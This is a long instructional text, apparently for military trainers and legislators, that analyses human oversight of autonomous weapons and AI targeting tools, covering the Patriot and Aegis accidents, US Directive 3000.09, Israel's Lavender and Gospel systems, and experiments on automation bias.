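- Conditions for aborting: the weapon breaks off if, for example, a person appears beside the target. It can do this only for things its sensors and software can detect.
- Lost communications: if the radio link fails, the weapon flies home, crashes in an empty place or carries on.

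Area and duration determine how many civilian objects the weapon examines. Suppose its software wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles, as in the launcher example, and 100 of them cross the search area every hour. In two hours it examines 200. If its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the commander halves both the area and the time, the weapon examines 50 vehicles and the chance falls to about 40%. That is still far too high for a weapon that attacks whatever it flags, so the commander needs a stricter threshold or a place without civilian traffic.

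The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, makes such limits a design requirement in the United States. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get input from the operator, so a weapon that has lost its link to the operator must stop.

Every choice about what a weapon should do when it loses communications has a drawback. If it aborts, an enemy can defeat it with a jammer. If it continues, nobody can recall it, even after a ceasefire. A commander might reasonably let it continue against a warship far from any shipping lane, but not over this valley.

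### What may change in two hours

Learners can see why duration matters by comparing what the commander knows at launch with what may be true later, as the table does for an invented launch at 14:00.

| What the commander knows at 14:00 | What may have changed by 16:00 | A limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A drone filmed two launchers in the valley at 13:30 | The launchers have left, and farm lorries are parked under the same trees | A shorter search |
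| The villagers have moved out | Some have come back to feed their animals | An area that excludes the village and its road |
| The nearest friendly patrol is 15 km away | At 30 km/h, the patrol could have arrived by 14:30 | A boundary that the patrol also has on its map |
| The sky is clear | Snow is falling, and nobody has tested the software in snow | An order to abort in poor visibility |
| The launchers' crews are fighting | They are wounded or trying to surrender, so the law protects them | Probably none, unless a person is watching and can intervene |
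| The order to attack stands | A ceasefire has begun | A link that works, or an early expiry time |

The trainer hands out only the left-hand column and asks learners to write down their limits. The trainer then reveals the changes one at a time, and learners say whether their limits would have prevented a wrongful attack. Some will find that preventing one would have required a search too short for the weapon to be useful, in which case the right answer is to use a different weapon. The trainer should repeat the exercise with a radar on an uninhabited island, where a two-hour search may be reasonable.

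### Fifteen seconds in air defence

The commander of a loitering weapon may have hours to plan, but the supervisor of an air-defence system often has seconds. Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 km away, closing at 600 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds (30,000 ÷ 600). If the system needs 10 seconds to track it and the interceptor needs 25 seconds to reach it, the supervisor has 15 seconds to decide.

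Learners can try this against a clock, comparing a track's height, speed and identity signal with a list of expected flights. The trainer then changes the numbers. At 800 metres a second, the missile arrives in 37.5 seconds and leaves the supervisor 2.5 seconds to decide. If six missiles come at the original speed, one supervisor has an average of 2.5 seconds for each. Nobody can check an identification in that time. The decisions that matter are when to switch on automatic fire, what counts as a threat, and who keeps airliners out of the area.

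Learners also need to know what happens if the supervisor does nothing. A supervisor who hesitates lets an incoming missile through if the system needs approval to fire, but could let it bring down an airliner if it fires unless someone stops it. The person who chose between these modes therefore made one of these mistakes more likely than the other.

### Accidents with Patriot and Aegis

Accidents with supervised air defence are much better documented than recent attacks by AI-guided drones. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. With both systems, the crew can identify threats and fire, the system can identify threats while the crew fires, or the system can do both while a person can halt the attack. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic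 engagement Patriot's default. The Navy preferred human decisions and had several qualified sailors help identify a tracked object.

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three people, according to CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. Kahn and colleagues report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a person confirmed the engagement after Patriot, which was not firing automatically, misidentified the target. They blame automation bias, which they trace to the system's automatic default, rote training and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War.

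The low base rate of missiles also made mistakes likely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot might have countered and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the war. If a system mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. This calculation overstates the problem for any one battery, because many of those aircraft never came near it.

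Better training might not have saved the Tornado. The battery that shot it down lacked its communications suite, which was still in transit. A Defense Science Board review of Patriot's performance in the war found both human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission.

In the best-known Aegis accident, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend.

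Kahn and colleagues write only that the Vincennes crew "did not seem to recognize" the correct information. That does not establish algorithm aversion, which would mean the crew had rejected the output. People who misread a display under stress may need a clearer display, or practice in reading values aloud to each other, more than a lesson about trust.

The comparison does not establish which service had the safer practice, because it rests on a few accidents 15 years apart, with no count of the times each crew decided correctly. The Navy preferred human decisions, but it also set a default in advance. A 1991 training manual required crews to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and the contact gave no correct identification reply.

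*Machine Failing* (2024) instead attributes both the Vincennes and the 2003 shootdowns to flaws in how the military develops and buys software. It also describes an earlier Patriot failure, in which the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group ARI similarly argues that the conditions for oversight are largely set by the time a weapon is in service.

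These explanations are compatible with automation bias, since poor software and poor training can make each other worse. They also mean that procurement officials need to study these accidents as much as crews do, because an operator can learn to question a display but cannot redesign it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made this point about the previous version, and it still holds for the 2023 text.

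Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The officials check, among other things, that the design stays within the commander's limits and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or place of use requires a new review.

Many weapons are exempt from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need it. Supervised systems such as Patriot and Aegis are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision clarified the process but imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous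 weapons.

The rules on testing and training have no such exemptions for semi-autonomous weapons or air defences. The military must test weapons in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and test them again after changes. The services must certify that operators have been trained, and review the training so that operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do. The directive doesn't set a number of training hours or a pass mark.

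Written requirements do not guarantee that people follow them. GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so this is not evidence that anyone broke the directive. It does suggest that anyone approving a system should ask who will monitor it once it is in use.

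The directive is also due for revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days, by about 3 September, and annual reviews after that. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the one to teach, with a warning that it may soon change.

### Arguments about the definitions

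The directive's definitions depend on how people use a weapon. Like the chair of the Geneva talks, they distinguish a formation that people have selected from a whole category of targets. A semi-autonomous missile that attacks one selected formation becomes autonomous, and may need the senior review, if someone gives it a mode in which it searches for any tank of a certain model. Commanders need approval to make such a change in the field. The missile looks the same in both cases, so a trainer can give learners both sets of orders and ask what has changed.

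CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that people read the definition of an autonomous weapon as covering only the drone or missile, although the software that commands many drones may select the targets. It proposes that the definition cover any agent, in a munition or in a headquarters, that can select and engage targets without further human action. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the definition.

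CSIS has identified a gap in how people apply the directive, but the existing wording already covers part of it. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a drone that attacks targets chosen by software does not fit the description of a semi-autonomous weapon. A short clarification might be enough. CSIS also wants to include any agent whose actions *can lead to* a kill. That could bring in even a translation program, which would overload the reviewers.

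Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the waivers and the ambiguity of key terms. The glossary supports the criticism about ambiguity, since it defines "failure" and "target selection" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment", the policy's central standard.

### Reported autonomous attacks in Ukraine

Areej, writing in Homeland Security Newswire, recounts two reports from 2026 that may describe weapons that selected their own targets. Both are claims by interested parties. One is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer who stands to gain from reports that such drones work. In June, he said that ten "Terminator" drones had lost their communications link and then used onboard AI to find and attack targets, reportedly killing Russian soldiers.

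In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously. If it had no antenna, nobody was steering it by radio, but someone could still have entered coordinates for it to fly to before launch.

Analysts disagree on how common such weapons are. A CSIS paper says that no one has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone, with Russia coming closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief calls full autonomy rare and says most systems use AI for narrower jobs, such as steering through jamming. A diplomat or legislator who hears of an "autonomous attack" should ask who selected the target and what physical evidence or software log supports the answer.

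### The case for autonomy and the case for human judgment

Jamming gives armed forces a practical reason to want more autonomy. Most drones depend on a link to a pilot, and when jamming, distance or terrain cuts it, the drone is usually lost. Software that keeps following a target after the pilot has chosen it solves much of this problem while leaving the choice to the pilot. But it doesn't help if the link fails before the pilot has found a target. Then only a weapon that selects its own target can continue, and the commander has to rely on the limits set before launch.

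Speed is the best argument for automatic defence. The Cipher Brief describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that can destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. In a mass attack, waiting for approvals could cause more deaths than it prevents, as the 15-second example suggests. But this argument does not apply to a weapon that searches a valley for two hours, because its commander had time to think.

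Operators are also dying, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, according to the same article. CSIS adds that a single small attack drone can need three to six people. Autonomy would reduce the danger and the number of people needed. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants full autonomy eventually, but his nearer goal is to let operators control drones from anywhere in the country. That would take many of them away from the front while people still selected the targets.

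Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for human judgment by describing his own mistake. In Afghanistan in 2009, he was a US Army Ranger platoon leader and authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it decide in close ground combat. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, and soldiers must infer which from context.

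His story shows that people fail too, so it cannot prove that a person would do better than a machine. It does show someone taking responsibility at once, which no weapon can do. Ramos is more persuasive when he distinguishes between environments. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is less to confuse them. But even these settings can be confusing, as when the sky over Iraq in 2003 was full of friendly aircraft, or when the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

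### Pressure to loosen human approval

Governments are under pressure to allow more autonomy. *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), Semafor's short summary of Financial Times reporting from June, says British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That may be true, and it could give an adversary an advantage in speed, but it does not make a British weapon any better at recognising a civilian. The report describes a debate, and a trainer should not present it as a change of policy.

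US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He said war was changing faster than "the process to support it", and pointed to cheap computing and mass-produced precision weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and reach initial capability by 1 October.

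The command does not exist yet, and accounts differ on whether Congress must authorise it. Vincent writes that it must. The National Law Review says the president can create the command under existing law, though the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A rival Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. Legislators should look closely at that provision, since an organisation whose job is to field autonomous weapons quickly would also be testing them.

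None of these accounts of the command mentions a change to the rules on who must approve an attack. Other measures affect approval more directly. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy that requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and says that the department's dispute with Anthropic was partly about safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of 28 September on defences against drones calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and for commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That is sensible when drones are already attacking a base, but ten days gives a lawyer little time to discover that a test report covers only summer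 conditions.

When the revised Directive 3000.09 appears, legislators and their staff can compare it with the 2023 text. They should check which weapons are exempt from the senior review, who can grant a waiver, and whether a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must still end the engagement or get operator input before continuing.

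## Teaching the limits of human review

The American exemption for semi-autonomous weapons and Israel's assurances about Gospel both rely on a person to select or approve each target. That is a safeguard only if the person can catch the software's mistakes.

Trainers can start with some arithmetic. Suppose the software makes 1,000 target nominations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer who checks all of them catches 40% of the errors. The reviewer rejects 40 wrong nominations and approves the other 60. If the reviewer also approves every correct nomination, the commander receives 960, of which about 6% are wrong, compared with 10% before the review.

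The approval rate is a poor measure of how good the review was. This reviewer approved 96% of the nominations, a perfect reviewer would have approved 90%, and someone who never opened the files could have approved 100%. Rejecting more nominations does not necessarily make the review better. If the same reviewer also turned down 90 of the 900 correct nominations, the commander would lose 90 real targets and still receive the same 60 wrong ones. To measure how many errors a reviewer catches, a unit has to plant known errors among the nominations or thoroughly investigate a sample of the nominations afterwards.

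### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as some Patriot crews did in 2003 when they confirmed engagements against misidentified aircraft. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. For example, if a targeting display marks protected sites with blue boxes but nobody has entered a new clinic, an officer who sees no box may assume that someone has checked the building. Omissions are especially hard to catch for someone reviewing the software's nominations, because launchers that the software missed never reach the queue.

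Algorithm aversion causes the opposite mistakes. An analyst who has just seen the software label a tractor as a launcher may spend the next week rejecting correct nominations. People also seem to object especially to machine advice on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants who got advice from a robot often doubted that it could understand right and wrong, and none described following it blindly. But few people would say they follow advice blindly, so it is better to measure what they do.

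Fatigue makes rare errors harder to catch. If one nomination in 1,000 is wrong and an analyst reviews 200 a day, the analyst will see a wrong one about once every five days. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, and after four days of correct nominations the analyst has little reason to expect a mistake. A software update that removes most of the errors may therefore make the analyst less likely to notice the rest.

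Training can do least about a lack of independent information. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes software that determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any alternatives. The same happens to an analyst who receives a cropped image of the truck, the label "launcher" and a score. The analyst can judge whether the truck looks like a launcher, but can't learn from the file that a farm cooperative is moving pipes on similar trucks. Some of the 60 errors the reviewer missed may have been due to carelessness, while others may have been impossible to detect from the file.

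### Two experiments on machine advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with 135 undergraduates and then with 423 American adults online. Each participant made 12 decisions, all in the same way:

1. Eight aerial images flashed past, each for 0.65 seconds and each with a symbol meaning "enemy" or "civilian ally".
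2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and how sure they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed. It had said beforehand that it could be wrong, but participants did not know that its answers were random.
4. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, the students changed their answer 58% of the time and the online participants 67%. The students' first answers were right in 72% of all trials, but only 54% of their answers were right after the robot disagreed. Among the online participants, accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. The loss over a whole session was about half as large, because the robot disagreed in only half the trials and participants nearly always kept their answer when it agreed.

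The robot's appearance made little difference. Online participants changed their answer 65% of the time even when the advice came as text from a plain machine, which is closer to a military display than a talking humanoid. Those who kept their first answer had been more confident in it. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", so a recommendation to attack may have less influence than one to hold fire.

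*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, appears to reach the opposite result. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting decision-support system and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. One of the researchers, Yahli Shereshevsky, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The study found no evidence of automation bias, though he stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations.

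The two studies conflict about how readily people defer to a machine when lives are at stake, but they made different comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers before and after hearing from a machine. They had no group with a human adviser, so they can't rule out that a confident stranger would have changed just as many minds. *Black Box Warfare* compared machine advice with human advice. In that comparison, people who trusted both too much, but the human slightly more, would look averse to algorithms even though they were approving many bad strikes.

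The participants and their tasks also differed. Students and online volunteers tried to remember a symbol they had seen for less than a second, and nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. Changing an uncertain answer was reasonable if they thought the robot had seen the images better. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble military procedure and call for tests on people with relevant expertise. The Israeli participants had that background, but they were judging simulated cases. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether they behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching.

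*Black Box Warfare* is therefore the better guide to how military personnel react when they learn that a recommendation comes from AI, while the drone simulation is more informative about reviewers who are unsure and have nothing else to consult. Trainers should teach both results. Neither study measured what share of a real system's errors its reviewers catch, so the 40% in the example remains an assumption until a unit tests its own reviewers.

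### A thousand targets in 24 hours

American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Georgia Tech (2026) quotes. If one person had approved them all in turn, without a break, that person would have had an average of about 86 seconds for each target.

| Arrangement | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One approver, working for 24 hours | 86 seconds |
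| 20 reviewers working in parallel round the clock | about 29 minutes |
| The same 20, with two people checking each target separately | about 14 minutes from each person |
| 20 reviewers in parallel, then one commander who approves everything | about 29 minutes, then 86 seconds |

A headquarters needs 60 people on eight-hour shifts to keep 20 posts filled round the clock. Legislators can work backwards from the number of targets to the staff needed to check them. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, and a force that plans to strike that many in a day has to show it has enough people to do the checks.

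The tempo alone does not show how good the review was. Planners may have prepared many of the targets weeks earlier, and 86 seconds could be enough for a commander to confirm that nothing has changed. Even a 29-minute review would be inadequate if the reviewer spent it rereading an outdated database entry, which may have been the problem with the school that American forces struck in the same campaign. A committee that hears a figure like this should ask how many people reviewed the targets, when they reviewed them, which sources they consulted and how many nominations they rejected.

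### Lavender, Gospel and the 20-second check

The best-known account of hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) summarises their claims. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking a proposed target and felt he had "zero added value as a human". Sources also described an internal assessment that found about one in ten identifications wrong.

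That error rate came from people describing an internal check, not from an independent audit. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and reviewers who caught 40% of the errors would have left about 2,200 of those people on it. The military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so neither number estimates wrongful deaths. Still, an error could endanger a family. Responsible Statecraft reports that soldiers entered Lavender's results into a program called "Where's Daddy", which alerted them when a suspect had come home.

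Gospel has sped up the process of nominating buildings and other objects as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, described an increase from 50 targets a year to 100 in one day during the May 2021 operation in Gaza. These figures count targets produced, and strikes may not have increased at the same rate. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vets Gospel's recommendations, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank.

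The Israeli military denies that its officers approve a machine's decisions without scrutiny. In June 2024 it said that analysts had to investigate Gospel's suggestions independently and get an authorised officer's approval. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that being listed in it did not make someone a lawful target.

The dispute returned in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. It features anonymous testimony from 24 Israeli military and intelligence personnel, according to JNS's *IDF rejects ‘NAZA’ claims of deliberate targeting of Gaza civilians*. Goodfriend (2026), in *“NAZA” and Israel’s History of Automated Warfare*, writes that journalists had already reported many of the film's operational details. In her view, the film adds the testimony of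 secular, apparently liberal young Israelis who had served in elite units.

The military published a ten-page reply on 1 October. According to Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’: IDF publishes full response to ‘NAZA’ film*, the reply states that AI "has never independently selected targets" and that the people interviewed usually knew only the first stages of the process. In JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’*, a military source lists five stages: intelligence, planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and a final assessment that can use real-time information. In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official counts seven stages.

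The military fairly points out that its critics could not see the whole process. An analyst who spent 20 seconds on a name may not know that a lawyer later spent an hour on the strike. But a strike can pass through several stages without anyone carefully checking the target's identity. Planners can choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm well while assuming that the target is a militant. The military source told JNS that a separate officer verifies the intelligence and that lawyers also review it. It remains unclear whether those people consulted anything other than Lavender's data, and for how long. Accounts from anonymous officers and a military defending itself cannot settle this, but records of who opened which file, and when, could. The officers' accounts are detailed enough to justify an independent review of those records.

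Critics sometimes cite the pace of attacks to support the claim that officers approved targets in seconds. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that officers could approve targets in seconds, and notes that the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war. That is about 430 a day. A single approver working round the clock would have more than three minutes for each target, and a team would have much longer. The evidence for 20-second checks is therefore the officers' testimony, and the number of targets cannot be used to confirm or refute it.

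### When every approval is defensible

Even reviewers who made no mistakes could approve far more destruction than anyone intended, because they judge one strike at a time. Humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armed forces have always left many targets alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. In work with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, Shereshevsky argues that decision-support systems weaken this restraint. In his illustration, analysts working by hand might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year.

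One of their proposals is to tighten the rule on proportionality for strikes that rely on such systems. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed numerical limit, or allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" would be hard to define, and that the defending side might respond by placing more of its fighters among civilians.

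He also leaves open whether a military without these systems would cause much less destruction. Ben Daniel believes that Israel could not have killed on such a scale without AI, but a conversation he recounts from the first days of the war suggests otherwise. When the chief of staff told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that the military did not have 5,000 approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly answered, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings. His government might have bombed heavily even with a shorter list. Individual approvals will not show a legislator the total number of strikes or expected civilian deaths. Someone has to add these up every day and have the authority to order a slower pace.

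### Explanations, delays and second opinions

Showing reviewers why the software made its recommendation is the remedy with the most direct military evidence. *Black Box Warfare* found that such explanations reduced algorithm aversion and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information "eliminated" the gap between human and machine sources. Hood's 2023 study for the US National Intelligence University found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent's recommendations were easier to explain, though people who considered themselves experts still engaged grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

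Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. Explanations may do harm if they lead reviewers to approve more of the 100 wrong nominations as well as more of the 900 correct ones. In Hood's work, people who did not consider themselves experts accepted more recommendations when the software varied how it presented them, so presentation alone can affect acceptance. A buyer should therefore ask for a test in which some of the explained recommendations are wrong.

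The content of the explanation also matters. *Black Box Warfare* showed participants three pieces of source data in its second experiment, according to a comment on Schneier's blog by someone who had read the paper. Source data is more useful to a reviewer than a paragraph of reasons generated by a language model, because the reviewer can check it.

A forced delay stops people from clicking through a queue, but it helps only if they can use the time to learn something. In the drone simulation, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and many still followed the robot because the symbol they needed was no longer visible. The analyst with the truck's file has the same problem unless they can use the delay to watch the full video or call the liaison officer. A required five minutes for each of 1,000 nominations would also take 83 hours of staff time.

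Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the machine's answer is more promising. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures that made people think analytically reduced overtrust. They suggest requiring people to deliberate before the AI gives its advice, or having it give advice only on request. But their own participants had committed to an answer first, and most still gave it up when the robot disagreed. The study had no group that saw the robot's answer first, so reversals might have been even more common without the initial judgment.

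Recording the first judgment also helps investigators. If an analyst wrote "farm lorry" and changed it to "launcher" after seeing the label, the software probably changed the analyst's mind. But a file's presence in a queue of nominations already reveals what the software concluded. To get an independent first judgment, a unit would have to mix in images of vehicles that the software had not flagged, and analysts would then spend part of their day on vehicles that nobody intends to attack.

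Adding a second reviewer can help a great deal, make no difference, or make the result worse. Suppose there are 100 errors and each reviewer independently catches 40% of those they see. The first leaves 60 and the second leaves 36. But if those 60 errors look correct to anyone who reads the same file, the second reviewer will approve them all. If each reviewer relaxes because the other is also checking, and each catches only 20%, 64 errors remain, more than the 60 one attentive reviewer would have left. A unit should therefore hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second and give the second a different source to consult, such as the original recording instead of its translation.

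Learners can discover the limits of review for themselves in an exercise with 20 invented target nominations, two of them wrong. One mistake is visible in the file, such as a drone image dated three weeks before the radio intercept that supposedly confirms it. The other appears only in a liaison officer's note, which the trainer keeps in a separate folder and hands over only if asked. Half the class gets 20 seconds for each file and the other half gets three minutes. More people in the slower group will probably notice the visible mistake. The trainer then gives everyone another three minutes with the second wrong file, and nobody will find the mistake until somebody asks what other sources there are.

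## Choosing teaching methods that improve judgment

Working through the 20 files teaches learners about the limits of review, but it may not make them better at reviewing the next file. A trainer planning a two-hour session needs to know whether a lecture, a demonstration or practice most improves people's later decisions. Few experiments have measured this, and their results differ.

Any such experiment has to count two sorts of mistake. Suppose a learner judges 100 target nominations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and then judges a similar set after taking one of two courses:

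| | Right nominations accepted (of 80) | Wrong nominations accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72 | 14 | 78 |
| After course A | 56 | 8 | 68 |
| After course B | 72 | 8 | 84 |

Both courses reduced the number of wrong nominations the learner accepted from 14 to 8. But course A achieved this by making the learner suspicious of every nomination, which also led them to reject 16 real targets. They are hardly better at telling right nominations from wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance on AI, adds that agreement rates do not show how the advice influenced people. Recording each person's answer before and after the advice helps to show this.

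### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from features such as the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They had five practice rounds with immediate feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had only 7 or 10 seconds for each picture and part of the aircraft was hidden.

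In about eight rounds out of nine, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant answered, and the participant could then change their mind. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, using a two-question quiz and questions about their experience of AI and how much they had heard about it. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

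If they are right, a short introductory course could lead officers who know nothing about AI, and are wary of it, to trust it too much. That is a good reason to test learners after such a course. But the experiment does not show that courses have this effect, because the researchers measured people's existing background and did not assign anyone to training. People who read a lot about AI may differ from others in many other ways.

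The 25% also includes both changes from a wrong answer to a right one, where people used the advice well, and changes where the advice misled them. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were for the better rose from about half to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This supports the idea that people with more background use advice better, but it is little help in judging whether people with a moderate amount do worse than beginners.

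The top of the curve is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. One question asked which types of AI exist, and the correct answer was supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. An officer could know those terms without knowing that a detector trained in summer may fail in snow.

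Skill at the task itself was associated with an almost equally large difference in how often people changed their answers after AI advice. People who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. The skilled group also paid more attention to testing. They changed about 20% of their answers when the AI had undergone extensive testing and 16% when it had not, while the description of its testing made little difference to people who had done badly in practice.

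### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains US Army officers (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
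| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| The same, when the adviser had undergone extensive testing | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| The same, when the adviser was still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

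The switching rates in the paper's text are about half those in its tables, and the paper does not explain why. The nine-country study reports 23% for its whole sample, which suggests that the higher rates, in the tables, are the share of answers that people changed. By either set of rates, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. A trainer can therefore quote this comparison but should be careful with the percentages.

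Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when an adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still being tested, while the public treated the two almost alike. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible if the description of the testing is true. It did not help the cadets in the experiment, because both advisers were wrong equally often. Officers who respond to the words "extensively tested" also need to be able to read the test report, or they will be swayed just as much by the same claim in a supplier's brochure.

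The most important result is how often people followed wrong advice. The paper also states that cadets did so in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, but these appear to be percentages of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. About half of the advice was wrong, so the rates for rounds with wrong advice are roughly twice as high, which fits the adjusted figures of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

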